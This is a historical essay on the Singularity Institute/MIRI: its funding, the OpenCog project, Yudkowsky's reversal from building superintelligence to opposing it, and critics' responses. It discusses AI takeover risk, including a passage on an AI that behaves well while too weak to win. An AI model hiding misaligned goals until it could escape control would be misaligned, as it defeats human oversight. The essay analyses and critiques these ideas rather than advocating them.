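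"Founded to develop safe AI" is also half accurate. Within three months of its founding, the institute had promised a friendly AI, and it used the word "Friendly" on its first tax return. But Yudkowsky then thought of friendliness as a fallback in case superintelligences turned out not to be moral on their own, and he did not intend to wait for it. The short history that the institute was giving out in 2011 avoided the problem by naming the founders and the year but omitting their goal. The New Statesman (2025) came closer, giving the original goal as the creation of "a transhuman artificial intelligence". It omitted only that the founders wanted this within ten years and expected the AI to be kind.

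## Growth and the move to Silicon Valley, 2004 to 2008

The institute had had a manager for only ten weeks when it announced in May 2004 that it would start no dangerous project without proof. Over the next four years it moved to California, found a rich patron and began to hold conferences. The clearest change the new people made to its work was to have it pay programmers to write a general AI, but they were mostly not the source of its new caution.

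### Two directors and a bulletin

Tyler Emerson became executive director on 4 March 2004. The Singularity Institute listed his specialities as nonprofit management, marketing, fundraising, leadership and planning. On 7 April Michael Anissimov, an active volunteer for two years, became advocacy director. His job was to represent the institute at conferences, approach potentially sympathetic groups and people, and write for a wider public. These appointments left Yudkowsky free to work on theory.

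The group still operated mostly online. Volunteers met every Sunday evening in a chat room to make plans. In the first bulletin, Emerson's telephone number had a Missouri area code and the institute's had an Atlanta one.

Emerson asked everyone who agreed with the institute in principle to become a regular donor, but he had few at first. The bulletin listed eight named donors and one anonymous donor for March and April. Their gifts come to about $9,200 if the monthly donors paid in both months. Edwin Evans, who later chaired the board, gave $7,000 of that. Emerson's matching drive to pay Yudkowsky ran from July to October and raised $35,000, according to *Singularity Institute*. That was enough to support Yudkowsky for a year by his own 2002 estimate, which was about $32,000 without free housing.

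The institute also began sponsoring other people's events. It supported the transhumanists' Transvision conference in Toronto in August 2004 and in Caracas in July 2005. A volunteer, Michael Roy Ames, set up a Canadian branch so that Canadian donors could claim tax relief.

### Why it moved

According to Timelines Wiki, the institute moved from the Atlanta area to the San Francisco Bay Area on 2 February 2005. Yudkowsky arrived that month, and the institute then announced that he, Emerson and Anissimov were all living in the area. It hoped the move would improve its contact with donors and help it find team members and collaborators. These were ordinary reasons for a small charity to move and did not involve a new view of AI.

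People later argued about whether the move was worth the expense. In April 2011, Reinhart published *SIAI Fundraising* (Reinhart 2011), an early draft of his study of the institute's tax returns. One reader asked in the comments why an organisation that mainly produced philosophical essays had to be in one of the most expensive places in the world, when its biggest donor knew how to use the Internet and could afford to fly. Another replied that the institute would probably never have won that donor's support from Atlanta, because people who give large sums like to meet the recipients in person. He compared the institute to the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia and had moved from Florida to San Francisco. Within a year or two of moving, the foundation was receiving gifts of millions of dollars.

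Peter Thiel's first known support for the Singularity Institute came less than eleven months after its move to Silicon Valley.

### Peter Thiel

Thiel had co-founded the payments company PayPal and was running an investment fund, Clarium Capital. From 20 December 2005 to 19 February 2006 he matched donations to the institute, up to $100,000. The drive reached that limit and raised $200,000 in total. The institute's annual income had been below $100,000 in every year through 2004.

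Thiel joined the institute's board of advisors six days before the drive closed. Advisors have no vote, so the institute could use his name while its directors kept formal control.

The institute said it would spend the money on more full-time staff, a second full-time research fellow, and the first Singularity Summit, a public conference at Stanford in May 2006. According to *Singularity Summit 2008 open for registration*, Emerson, Kurzweil and Thiel founded the summit. The summit and the additional staff would strengthen the organisation rather than its research, although the new staff might have done research too.

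A larger appeal followed in May 2007. Boing Boing's *Singularity Institute raising money for "stable self-improving systems"* (2007) carried a notice from "Tyler", presumably Emerson, about a $400,000 matching challenge backed by Thiel. The money would fund a long-term research programme to develop safe and stable self-improving systems. At the same time, the institute released a ten-minute video that included interviews with Aubrey de Grey, who studies ageing, and Christine Peterson of the Foresight Institute, among others. It started a blog later that month.

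Thiel was probably not the only funder of the challenge, although Fight Aging!'s *A Little Friendly Cooperative Competition* describes him as funding all of it. The announcement included thanks to "matching fund donors" in the plural, and the tax records show a gift of $125,000 from him for 2007. The same post reported that Kurzweil was joining the board of directors. Five years earlier, Yudkowsky had complained that Kurzweil's picture of the Singularity left nothing for anyone to do about it.

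### Income, spending and staff

In *SIAI—An Examination*, Reinhart plotted the institute's yearly income and spending as graphs. The numbers in his text, together with the fund drives and the rules for tax returns, set limits on each year:

| Year | Income | Spending | Known paid staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2004 | Under $100,000 | Less than income | Yudkowsky, Emerson |
| 2005 | At least $133,000 | At least $70,000, but less than income | Yudkowsky, Emerson |
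| 2006 | Well above 2005 | Less than income, with a jump in officers' pay | Yudkowsky, Emerson |
| 2007 | At least $323,000 | At least $102,000, but less than income | Yudkowsky, Emerson |
| 2008 | Under $1 million | More than income | Yudkowsky, Emerson, and two programmers on OpenCog |

The exact totals are in the returns, and ProPublica's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Inc* offers scans of them for every year from 2001.

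The staff column gives minimum counts. It leaves out Anissimov because his 2004 position may have been unpaid. Timelines Wiki records that the institute hired him as media director in early 2009, but leaves unclear whether he had left in between or only changed roles.

The limits for 2005 come from a mistake in the accounts. The institute began that year with $32,450. By the figures on its return it should have ended the year with $165,284, but its return for 2006 starts from only $95,105. Reinhart concluded that the money wasn't missing. The institute had apparently left most of its programme expenses out of the sum, and these were about the right size, at an estimated $72,000. Spending in 2005 was therefore at least the difference:

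$165,284 − $95,105 = $70,179.

Before anyone subtracted those expenses, the balance had grown by

$165,284 − $32,450 = $132,834,

and income must have been at least that much. The true surplus was $95,105 − $32,450, or about $63,000.

In 2007 the institute received at least $323,000 from three donors: $125,000 from Thiel, $123,000 from Robert Zahra and $75,000 from Brian Cartmell. Reinhart says these gifts made up most of that year's donations. The institute spent at least $101,577, the cost of that year's conference in San Francisco. This was more than it had received in all of 2004.

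The institute ran its only deficit of the period in 2008. Reinhart thought it was spending the previous year's surplus. The tax authorities had temporarily raised the limit for the short form from $100,000 of receipts to $1 million, so the institute could file it again that year without having shrunk to its old size.

Officers' pay jumped in 2006, then fell for several years while donations kept rising, so the extra money went to events and programmes rather than their salaries. Yudkowsky's base salary, however, rose by 20% in 2008. By 2010 the institute's income had reached $914,898, more than nine times its 2004 income.

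Reinhart had expected the institute to have a broad base of small donors, but found that Thiel and a handful of others supplied most of the money. He warned that the institute would have to cut its services if it lost any one of them. It had far more money than in 2002, when it depended on one married couple, but its funding was only somewhat more secure.

### Goertzel and OpenCog

The institute made Ben Goertzel its director of research in 2007. He had run Webmind, the AI company that Yudkowsky had hoped in 2000 to win over to Friendly AI, and now led a smaller one called Novamente. Lifeboat Foundation's *Dr. Ben Goertzel* credits him with more than 70 publications.

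In 2008 he started OpenCog, an open-source project aimed at human-level AI and beyond. Novamente donated a large body of code and designs from the previous seven years. According to OpenCog's *The Open Cognition Project*, the institute paid for a full-time engineer, Gustavo Gama, and a part-time developer, Joel Pitt, from January 2008.

Histories of the institute also mention eleven interns who worked on OpenCog that summer. Google Open Source Blog's *OpenCog and GSoC* (2008) explains that Google paid all eleven through its Summer of Code programme for students who write open-source software, and that some of them worked on a sister project for analysing biological data. The institute began a separate intern programme of its own the same year.

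The students did useful, modest work. One found a faster way for OpenCog's language software to work out the grammar of a sentence. Another moved a system for reasoning with probabilities out of Novamente's private code, and a third built a graphical interface for biologists.

OpenCog appeared to contradict the institute's earlier positions. The institute had given up open source in 2000 and promised in 2004 to wait for proof, but OpenCog was a public project aimed at human-level AI and had no such proof.

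There are several possible explanations, and more than one could be true. One is that OpenCog fitted the research programme. Singularity Institute's *Research Areas* (2011), a copy of an undated page, begins with a mathematical theory of "ethical general intelligence" and says that nobody had yet connected the existing theory with practical designs for general AI. To make that connection, the institute would have needed a practical design to work with. The page may well date from Goertzel's time there, since it uses his favourite abbreviation, AGI. The purpose stated on the 2007 tax return also fits this explanation.

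People speaking for the institute later gave a less flattering reason, that it had wanted credibility. Some potential supporters had said they weren't interested in an organisation that wrote no code, so it took on OpenCog. Others had complained that Yudkowsky had no academic credentials, so it appointed a director of research who had them. By this account, neither step did much to change people's opinions. People on the institute's side also played down Goertzel's role, saying that he had never drawn a salary, that he had long opposed the institute's ideas, and that the whole arrangement was Emerson's mistake.

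Goertzel's own account, in *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)* (2010), agrees on most of the facts. He wrote that he had never directed any research at the institute apart from OpenCog. Other people ran the rest, and talk of closer collaboration came to nothing, which he considered normal for a small start-up. He was grateful for the money, which he said had been instrumental in starting the project. The relationship faded after Emerson handed the leadership to Michael Vassar. When the institute decided that OpenCog was no longer part of its focus, Goertzel gave up the title and stayed on as an adviser.

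Both accounts date from after the two sides had parted, when each had reasons to play down the connection. The Lifeboat biography describes a much larger role, but this is what the title was supposed to involve. Since both sides later agreed that he had directed only OpenCog, they are probably right about what he did.

It also seems likely that nobody at the institute who worried about unfriendly AI expected OpenCog to succeed soon. Yudkowsky had told Hibbard in 2003 that AIs incapable of rapid self-improvement did not worry him, and a better parser is a long way from a seed AI. The 2004 promise covered only projects with "a major potential for existential risk". If OpenCog had no such potential, funding it did not break the promise. This defence is coherent but awkward for a sponsor, because it makes the project acceptable only while it isn't close to its goal.

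### What they disagreed about

The disagreement that the arrangement had hidden became public in October 2010. Goertzel had written on his blog about his work, which the institute had been funding two years earlier. Readers influenced by the institute replied that they hoped the work would fail, because they believed that creating a general AI without a proof of friendliness amounted to killing everyone.

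Goertzel said he had never found the argument for this view laid out clearly, so he put it together himself from four claims:

1. A mind picked at random from all possible minds would probably not be friendly to people.
2. Human values are complex and fragile, so an AI with roughly the right ones may soon end up with little respect for them.
3. Once an AI is intelligent enough, it will quite probably improve itself so fast that nobody can stop it.
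4. Unless its design is provably friendly, the AI that results will probably not respect people's right to exist.

He found the first claim plausible and doubted the others. Human values had changed constantly and survived, which suggested to him that they were robust. He thought a sudden take-off was possible, but only after an AI had clearly shown the general intelligence of a very clever person, and he expected progress to that point to be gradual. He was more worried about malicious people using early AIs as weapons.

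He also doubted that anyone could ever produce the proof. A proof about a machine in the real world depends on the laws of physics, which people keep revising. It also needs a precise definition of what the machine must not do, and nobody knows how to turn "safe" or "friendly" into mathematics. He suspected that any highly intelligent system running on affordable computers would have to be somewhat unpredictable.

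He proposed building simple general AIs, such as artificial toddlers, game characters and household robots, and studying how they behaved. People could then use the results to develop a theory of AI ethics and decide whether to go on to superhuman AI, pause, or build an "AGI Nanny" to watch over humanity and stop dangerous technologies.

Goertzel's objections weaken the demand for proof more than the fear behind it. If proof is impossible, nobody can satisfy the institute's rule, but going ahead could still be dangerous. Yudkowsky had told Hibbard in 2003 that an AI with the wrong goal may behave well while it is too weak to win, and Goertzel's experiments face the same problem. But Goertzel was right that general AI would arrive in stages. People have since had many weaker systems to study, though these were neural networks trained on text, not designs like OpenCog.

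### How much the newcomers changed

Thiel can't have caused the institute's change of view, because its promise about proof came nineteen months before his matching drive began, and Yudkowsky had reached the same conclusion for himself in about late 2002. Emerson probably didn't cause it either, although he sent out the bulletin that announced the promise. He had been at the institute for ten weeks, his background was in running charities, and the promise matches what Yudkowsky says he had already decided. Emerson's contribution was most likely to make Yudkowsky's personal decision the institute's policy.

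He and the donors did change how many people heard about the institute, and from whom. Before 2004 it reached people mainly through mailing lists and the Foresight Institute's gatherings. By 2007 it had a video, a blog, and an annual conference, and was associated with Thiel and Kurzweil.

The message that reached this larger public was, if anything, milder than the one in the first bulletin. In 2004 the institute had spoken of existential risk and proof. KurzweilAI's *Singularity Institute Blog Launched* (2007) describes the institute as a research and educational group that wanted AI to live up to its promise and help everybody. The appeal for $400,000 mentioned the opportunity before the risk. Such phrases are normal in fundraising and don't show that anyone had stopped worrying, but they also don't suggest that the people who wrote them had only recently introduced the institute to these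 worries.

In November 2002, Yudkowsky faced the prospect of taking an ordinary job. Fund drives, and later a salary, let him continue his work full-time instead, and from 2006 he could write the long series of essays on rationality that spread his new views.

There is no sign that Thiel, Zahra or Cartmell asked the institute to be more or less cautious, though its dependence on a few rich people might also have changed its mission to suit them. The only recorded pressure from supporters was the demand that it write code, which pushed it towards building AI.

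Emerson left early in 2009, and Vassar introduced himself as president that February. OpenCog then lost its place at the institute. By October 2010, according to Goertzel, the institute's research group was not attempting any practical work on general AI because it considered such work too dangerous without a proof.

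## How later writers explain the reversal

Yudkowsky and the Atkinses set up the institute in 2000 to do practical work on general AI, but by 2010 it considered that work too dangerous to attempt. Later writers agree on this but disagree about how much changed. Yudkowsky and MIRI say the institute made a mistake and corrected it. Some critics reply that it never stopped hoping for a paradise made by machines. Other writers focus more on the institute's effect on everyone else, and think it helped start the AI race, which it now wants to stop.

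### The institute's own account

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares write that Yudkowsky began trying to build a superintelligence in 2000, realised in 2001 that it wouldn't necessarily turn out friendly, and in 2003 that this problem would be hard. They describe MIRI as the first organised group to say that somebody should start on the problem before it became an emergency, but admit that MIRI didn't say this at first.

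The dates are roughly right, though the first realisation had come by November 2000, and his 2008 memoirs put the second in late 2002.

The omissions matter more. By 2000, Yudkowsky had considered the possibility that a superintelligence might kill people and had accepted it, but a reader of this summary would assume it hadn't occurred to him. *Move Fast and Kill All Humans*, Konstantinou's essay on the 2025 book, quotes him declaring in 1998 that his first allegiance was to the Singularity, not humanity: "If it comes down to Us or Them, I'm with Them."

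Yudkowsky had been mistaken about how minds work when he thought that a superintelligence would discover what was right and do it. He had also held the moral position that if it decided to exterminate humanity, people should accept the decision. He had to correct both beliefs, but the short explanation of his reversal covers only the first.

MIRI (2024) acknowledges that it began by trying to accelerate things, yet describes its goal "throughout its history" as making sure the long-term future goes well, especially by helping humanity get safely through the arrival of smarter-than-human AI. The founders did want the future to go well. But "safely" fits poorly with the first half of 2000, when the *Principles* accommodated even people who expected the Singularity to exterminate humanity.

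MIRI doesn't quite follow Yudkowsky's own advice when it claims to have had one goal all along. He once told Scientific American that people who make a mistake should say "Oops" and get on with their lives, rather than look for some way in which they were a little right.

Yudkowsky also left the reversal out when Kevin Roose interviewed him for a *New York Times* profile, reprinted as DT Next's *DoomsdAI*. Roose asked whether recent progress in understanding the inner workings of AI had changed his views. Yudkowsky answered that nothing in the last 25 years had invalidated the underlying theories, and compared the question to asking a physicist whether new discoveries had changed his mind about rocks falling off cliffs. One of these theories is "orthogonality", the idea that an AI doesn't automatically become friendlier as it becomes more intelligent. Twenty-five years before the interview,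 Yudkowsky was only just giving up the opposite view. He may have been using a round number, but anyone who took it literally would miss the reversal.

Still, the documents support the main claim, that Yudkowsky changed his mind about what an AI would do if nobody designed it to be good. In 1998 he told Bostrom that building moral values into an AI was "exactly the wrong answer", and in May 2004 the institute promised not to start a dangerous project without proof that the result would be good. The October 2002 website and the bulletin that announced the promise fit this claim less well, because both still treated the Singularity as something to work toward.

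### Fear of death

Watkins (2025), in *The guru of the AI apocalypse*, also sees a real change, but thinks that Yudkowsky's deepest motive stayed the same. In his account, Yudkowsky first delighted in the prospect of superhuman intelligence, then believed that AI could go wrong but that people could align it with human values, and finally rejected the idea that anyone could ever align it. Watkins argues that Yudkowsky was writing "about and against death" throughout, and points to his eulogy for his brother Yehuda, who died in 2004 at 19. Yudkowsky marked the death by giving $1,800 to his own institute, following a Jewish custom of donating to charity.

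The third stage is wrong, because Yudkowsky and Soares write that the alignment problem can be solved in principle. The motive is well documented, notably in the *Principles*. But a fear Yudkowsky had all along can't explain why he changed his mind around 2002, and his brother's death came too late to explain it. When he sided with "Them" in 1998, he was also willing to die, provided something better came of it. He seems to have hated pointless death in particular, which may be why the thought of an AI that killed everyone and achieved nothing affected him so strongly.

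Yudkowsky objects to this style of argument. When Scientific American suggested to him that the Singularity was an escapist fantasy, he replied that nobody can forecast empirical facts "by psychoanalyzing people". He is right that his motives are not evidence of what an AI would do, but they are fair evidence of why he founded the institute.

### The same utopia

In 2024 the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres published a paper in the journal *First Monday* on why companies want to build artificial general intelligence (AGI). Gebru and Torres trace the goal to seven overlapping movements, whose initials spell TESCREAL:

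- transhumanism
- Extropianism
- singularitarianism
- cosmism, which hopes that people will merge with machines and spread through space
- Rationalism, the movement for better reasoning that Yudkowsky founded
- effective altruism, which tries to do the most good with the available resources
- longtermism, which gives great weight to the far future

In "The TESCREAL Bundle" (2024), Timnit Gebru and Émile P. Torres argue that the values behind the goal of building artificial general intelligence come from the Anglo-American eugenics of the twentieth century, and that talk of "safety" and "benefiting humanity" helps its builders avoid accountability. They want researchers to work on well-defined tasks instead, because people can develop safety procedures for those.

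*The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*, which Torres published in Truthdig in 2023, treats the institute's reversal as a dispute within one movement. In Torres's account, the whole movement wanted superintelligence as the most direct route to abundance, immortality and the colonisation of space. As it came closer, some members began to fear that it would destroy both them and the utopia. "Doomers" like Yudkowsky and "accelerationists" like the investor Marc Andreessen disagree about how likely that is, but they want the same future.

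Torres applied the argument to MIRI in *Under a Mask of AI Doomerism, the Familiar Face of Eugenics*, published by Truthdig in October 2025. Its best evidence is a footnote to MIRI's 2024 report, where MIRI says that never building smarter-than-human systems "would be tragic" and that it wants humanity to build them once it knows how to do so safely. Yudkowsky told the computer scientist Stephen Wolfram that he wasn't worried about a better organism replacing him, only that the replacement wouldn't be better. Elsewhere he described a happy future of "beings of light" living in computers powered by the Sun, and added, "That was always the point".

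Torres distinguishes two meanings of "human extinction": terminal extinction, in which our species dies out, and final extinction, in which it dies out without leaving posthuman descendants. Torres thinks that Yudkowsky and Soares care only about final extinction, and so are not defending their readers when they warn of extinction.

The strongest support for this comes from comparing an early document with a late one. In *The Plan to Singularity* (2000), Yudkowsky did not count a war that killed billions as a complete failure if anyone survived to build an AI. When asked in 2023 how many people may die to prevent AGI, he replied, as Torres quotes him, that there should be enough survivors to reproduce and feed themselves, because then "there's still a chance of reaching the stars someday". Although his aim had changed from building AI to preventing it, in both cases he judged a catastrophe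 mainly by whether anyone would be left to build the future.

The institute's other early documents are also consistent with an unchanged goal. Every tax return from 2000 to 2006 gives the institute's purpose as creating a self-improving AI, and "Collective Volition" (2004) assumes that somebody will build a superintelligence. MIRI says in its strategy update that its goal has been the same throughout, but it disagrees with Torres about whether that goal was ever a good one.

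But a reading in which only the timetable changed leaves out an important change in the goal. Until 2000, Yudkowsky wanted whatever a superintelligence found to be right, even if people would hate it. In "Collective Volition" he wanted the AI to find out what humanity would want if it knew more, and to act on that. This moved the authority from the machine to the people it would affect.

Yudkowsky's reversal may not be complete. He told Daniel Faggella, who openly favours replacing humanity, that he would ultimately sacrifice all of humanity if that were the only reliable way to get superintelligences that care about each other and have fun, but he insisted that nobody faces this choice. In 1998 he had set no such conditions on what humanity's successors should be like.

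The charge of eugenics is harder to settle from the early record. The plan looked forward to adults re-engineered for rationality and children modified for intelligence. But an elite that enhanced only itself would have failed the test of globalism in the *Principles*.

Torres also accuses Yudkowsky and Soares of hiding their hopes from readers, who will take the title to mean that nobody should ever build superintelligence. This is overstated, because the book itself qualifies the warning. Its central claim, which DT Next quotes, is that everyone dies if somebody builds a superintelligence with "anything remotely like current techniques" and present understanding. MIRI itself published the footnote, and its timeline describes drafting an agreement to prevent the "premature" creation of superintelligence.

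One of the most damaging quotations is ambiguous. Yudkowsky wondered whether people might feel enough sentiment to "clear all the humans off the Earth" and leave the planet as a park. Torres takes this to mean eliminating them, but it could just as well mean that everyone moves somewhere else. Shortly before, Yudkowsky had said that he saw the case for letting existing people choose eternal youth without changes to their brains.

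### Becker's "useful idiots"

The science writer Adam Becker criticised the movement in his 2025 book *More Everything Forever*, and later that year reviewed *If Anyone Builds It* for *The Atlantic*. Karpf gives the review's title as "The Useful Idiots of AI Doomsaying" in *Here Lies Humanity, Dead by Fancy Autocomplete*, a conversation with Becker. As Konstantinou summarises it, Becker thinks that worrying about human extinction is enjoyable escapism that distracts from more ordinary and more serious threats. In his view, Yudkowsky and Soares share the fantasies of the executives they oppose, because both sides believe in a godlike AI and differ only over whether it will save or destroy us.

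Becker's version doesn't assume that anyone lied, because a useful idiot believes what he says. It also describes the institute's early years well. In 2000 Yudkowsky expected a seed AI's sudden rise to bring a good future, but by May 2003 he expected it to kill everyone unless the AI's goals were right. He had reconsidered what goals the AI would have but had barely changed his assumptions about how quickly it would become powerful.

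That is a fair criticism of how he changed his mind, but it isn't a reason to think the assumptions are false, since people can be right that something is coming whether they hope for it or dread it. Konstantinou dislikes the transhumanism as much as Becker does, but he thinks that calling AI snake oil or souped-up autocomplete understates the danger. He worries most that alignment will work and that powerful AI will then serve a handful of executives, investors and military leaders.

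### Brennan's reply

In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, in the magazine *Asterisk*, Brennan accepts part of the critics' case. Yudkowsky and Andreessen share assumptions that outsiders find strange: that human minds aren't special, that AI will largely determine the future, and that intelligences descended from humanity should spread through the stars. Brennan compares them to Republicans and Democrats, who would look much alike to a medieval peasant because both take voting and free speech for granted. Brennan thinks the TESCREAL label helps people notice these shared assumptions.

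Brennan objects that Torres treats everyone who holds one of these beliefs as holding all of them. Many effective altruists worry about AI but have no interest in becoming posthuman. Torres does define the label loosely. The 2023 article first defines a "TESCREAList" as someone who endorses most or all of the bundle, and later as anyone linked to more than one of its ideologies.

This objection hardly helps the Singularity Institute, whose founders were transhumanists, Extropians and Singularitarians at the same time. Another of Brennan's objections helps it more. Torres fears that people who believe in an enormous future will sacrifice living people to make that future very slightly more likely. Brennan answers that hardly anyone who works on AI risk reasons this way. People who work on it expect powerful AI within their own lifetimes and think it could well kill everyone, so the dispute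 with Torres is mostly about facts.

Yudkowsky's 1999 estimates support this. He thought humanity's chances of survival were so poor that he had reason for alarm even without considering trillions of future people.

Brennan also asks what Torres would put in the utopia's place. Torres has called for slowing or halting technological innovation and for ending attempts to control nature. Brennan replies that for most of history only half of children lived to 15, compared with 96% today, and that premature babies depend on machines. Brennan concludes that Torres also has a utopia in mind and that the two sides disagree only about what it should look like.

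That argument works better against Torres's wider programme than against the demand for a permanent ban on superintelligence, which a person can support while keeping incubators. Torres doubts that anyone could keep control of a system that constantly rewrites itself, and quotes the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who compares the idea to a perpetual motion machine. Yudkowsky tried to design such a system in *Creating Friendly AI* and still thinks it is possible in principle. For now, he and Torres both want the companies to stop.

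### Did the institute start the race?

On 3 February 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, posted that Yudkowsky had "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else". He wrote that Yudkowsky had got him and many others interested in AGI, had helped DeepMind get funded when hardly anyone took the subject seriously, and had been critical in the decision to start OpenAI (reproduced in Smoking Robot, 2023).

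Transformer's *Book Review* tells the reversal as a Greek tragedy, in which the warnings about AI's power proved intoxicating. Greg Brockman, an avid reader of Yudkowsky, co-founded OpenAI. Dario Amodei, who co-founded Anthropic, was an early follower of the effective altruist and rationalist movement that Yudkowsky helped create.

According to Konstantinou, DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg first took superintelligence seriously after hearing Yudkowsky give a talk. In 2010 Legg and his co-founder Demis Hassabis spoke at the institute's Singularity Summit, and Yudkowsky introduced them to Peter Thiel at a party in Thiel's townhouse. Thiel invested $2.25 million and became DeepMind's first major investor. Google bought the company in 2014 for somewhere between $400 million and $650 million.

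The introduction may have mattered little, since the two men were already guests in Thiel's house. The summit, which he had helped found, probably mattered more, because it brought people who wanted to build AGI together with Thiel, who was rich and took them seriously.

There is much less evidence for Yudkowsky's influence on OpenAI. Altman didn't explain how Yudkowsky had been critical to the decision to start it. Altman also had an obvious motive to share the blame, because two months before the post, Yudkowsky had more or less blamed him and his peers for the human extinction that Yudkowsky expected.

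Influencing a company's founders is also different from making AGI arrive sooner. Suppose that without Thiel, DeepMind would have raised its money *d* months later, and that each month of delay at DeepMind would have delayed the whole field by a fraction *f* of a month. The introduction then brought AGI closer by *f* × *d* months. If *d* is 12 and *f* is a quarter, that is three months. If another investor would have stepped in a month later and *f* is a tenth, it is three days. For Altman's remark to be literally true, Yudkowsky's total effect would have to be larger than that of the people who invented the methods, and of Altman himself.

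Evidence could narrow this down. Correspondence from 2010 would show which investors had already turned DeepMind down and who else was interested. Letters among OpenAI's founders from 2015, before anyone had a reputation to protect, would show whether they discussed Yudkowsky's arguments. A survey of early employees could ask what brought them into the field and what they would otherwise have done. Roose has made a start on this, as he regularly meets employees of leading AI companies who say that Yudkowsky's Harry Potter novel inspired their choice of career. But he wouldn't meet people at those companies who stayed out of the field because of the warnings. A full account would also have to credit Yudkowsky with the people who went into safety research. Asterisk's *More Was Possible* calls him inarguably the founder of that field and says that most people in it are probably there because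 of him.

The institute's documents from 2000 to 2005 only partly support this reading. They contain calls to speed up AI, from the plan of January 2000 to the bulletin of May 2004. If future founders absorbed that message, the effect was close to what the institute originally intended, and the only irony is that it came after Yudkowsky had changed his mind. However, nothing the institute built contributed to the race, so any acceleration came from its ideas and introductions.

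The race can't have caused the original reversal, which was complete before DeepMind or OpenAI existed. But it helps explain the later and larger change, from refusing to build an unproven AI to asking governments to stop everyone else. A rule that binds only one small charity does little good once rich companies are building unproven AI anyway. MIRI dates its AI governance programme and the expansion of its communications team to 2024, and its governance team has since adopted a research agenda focused on creating an "Off Switch".
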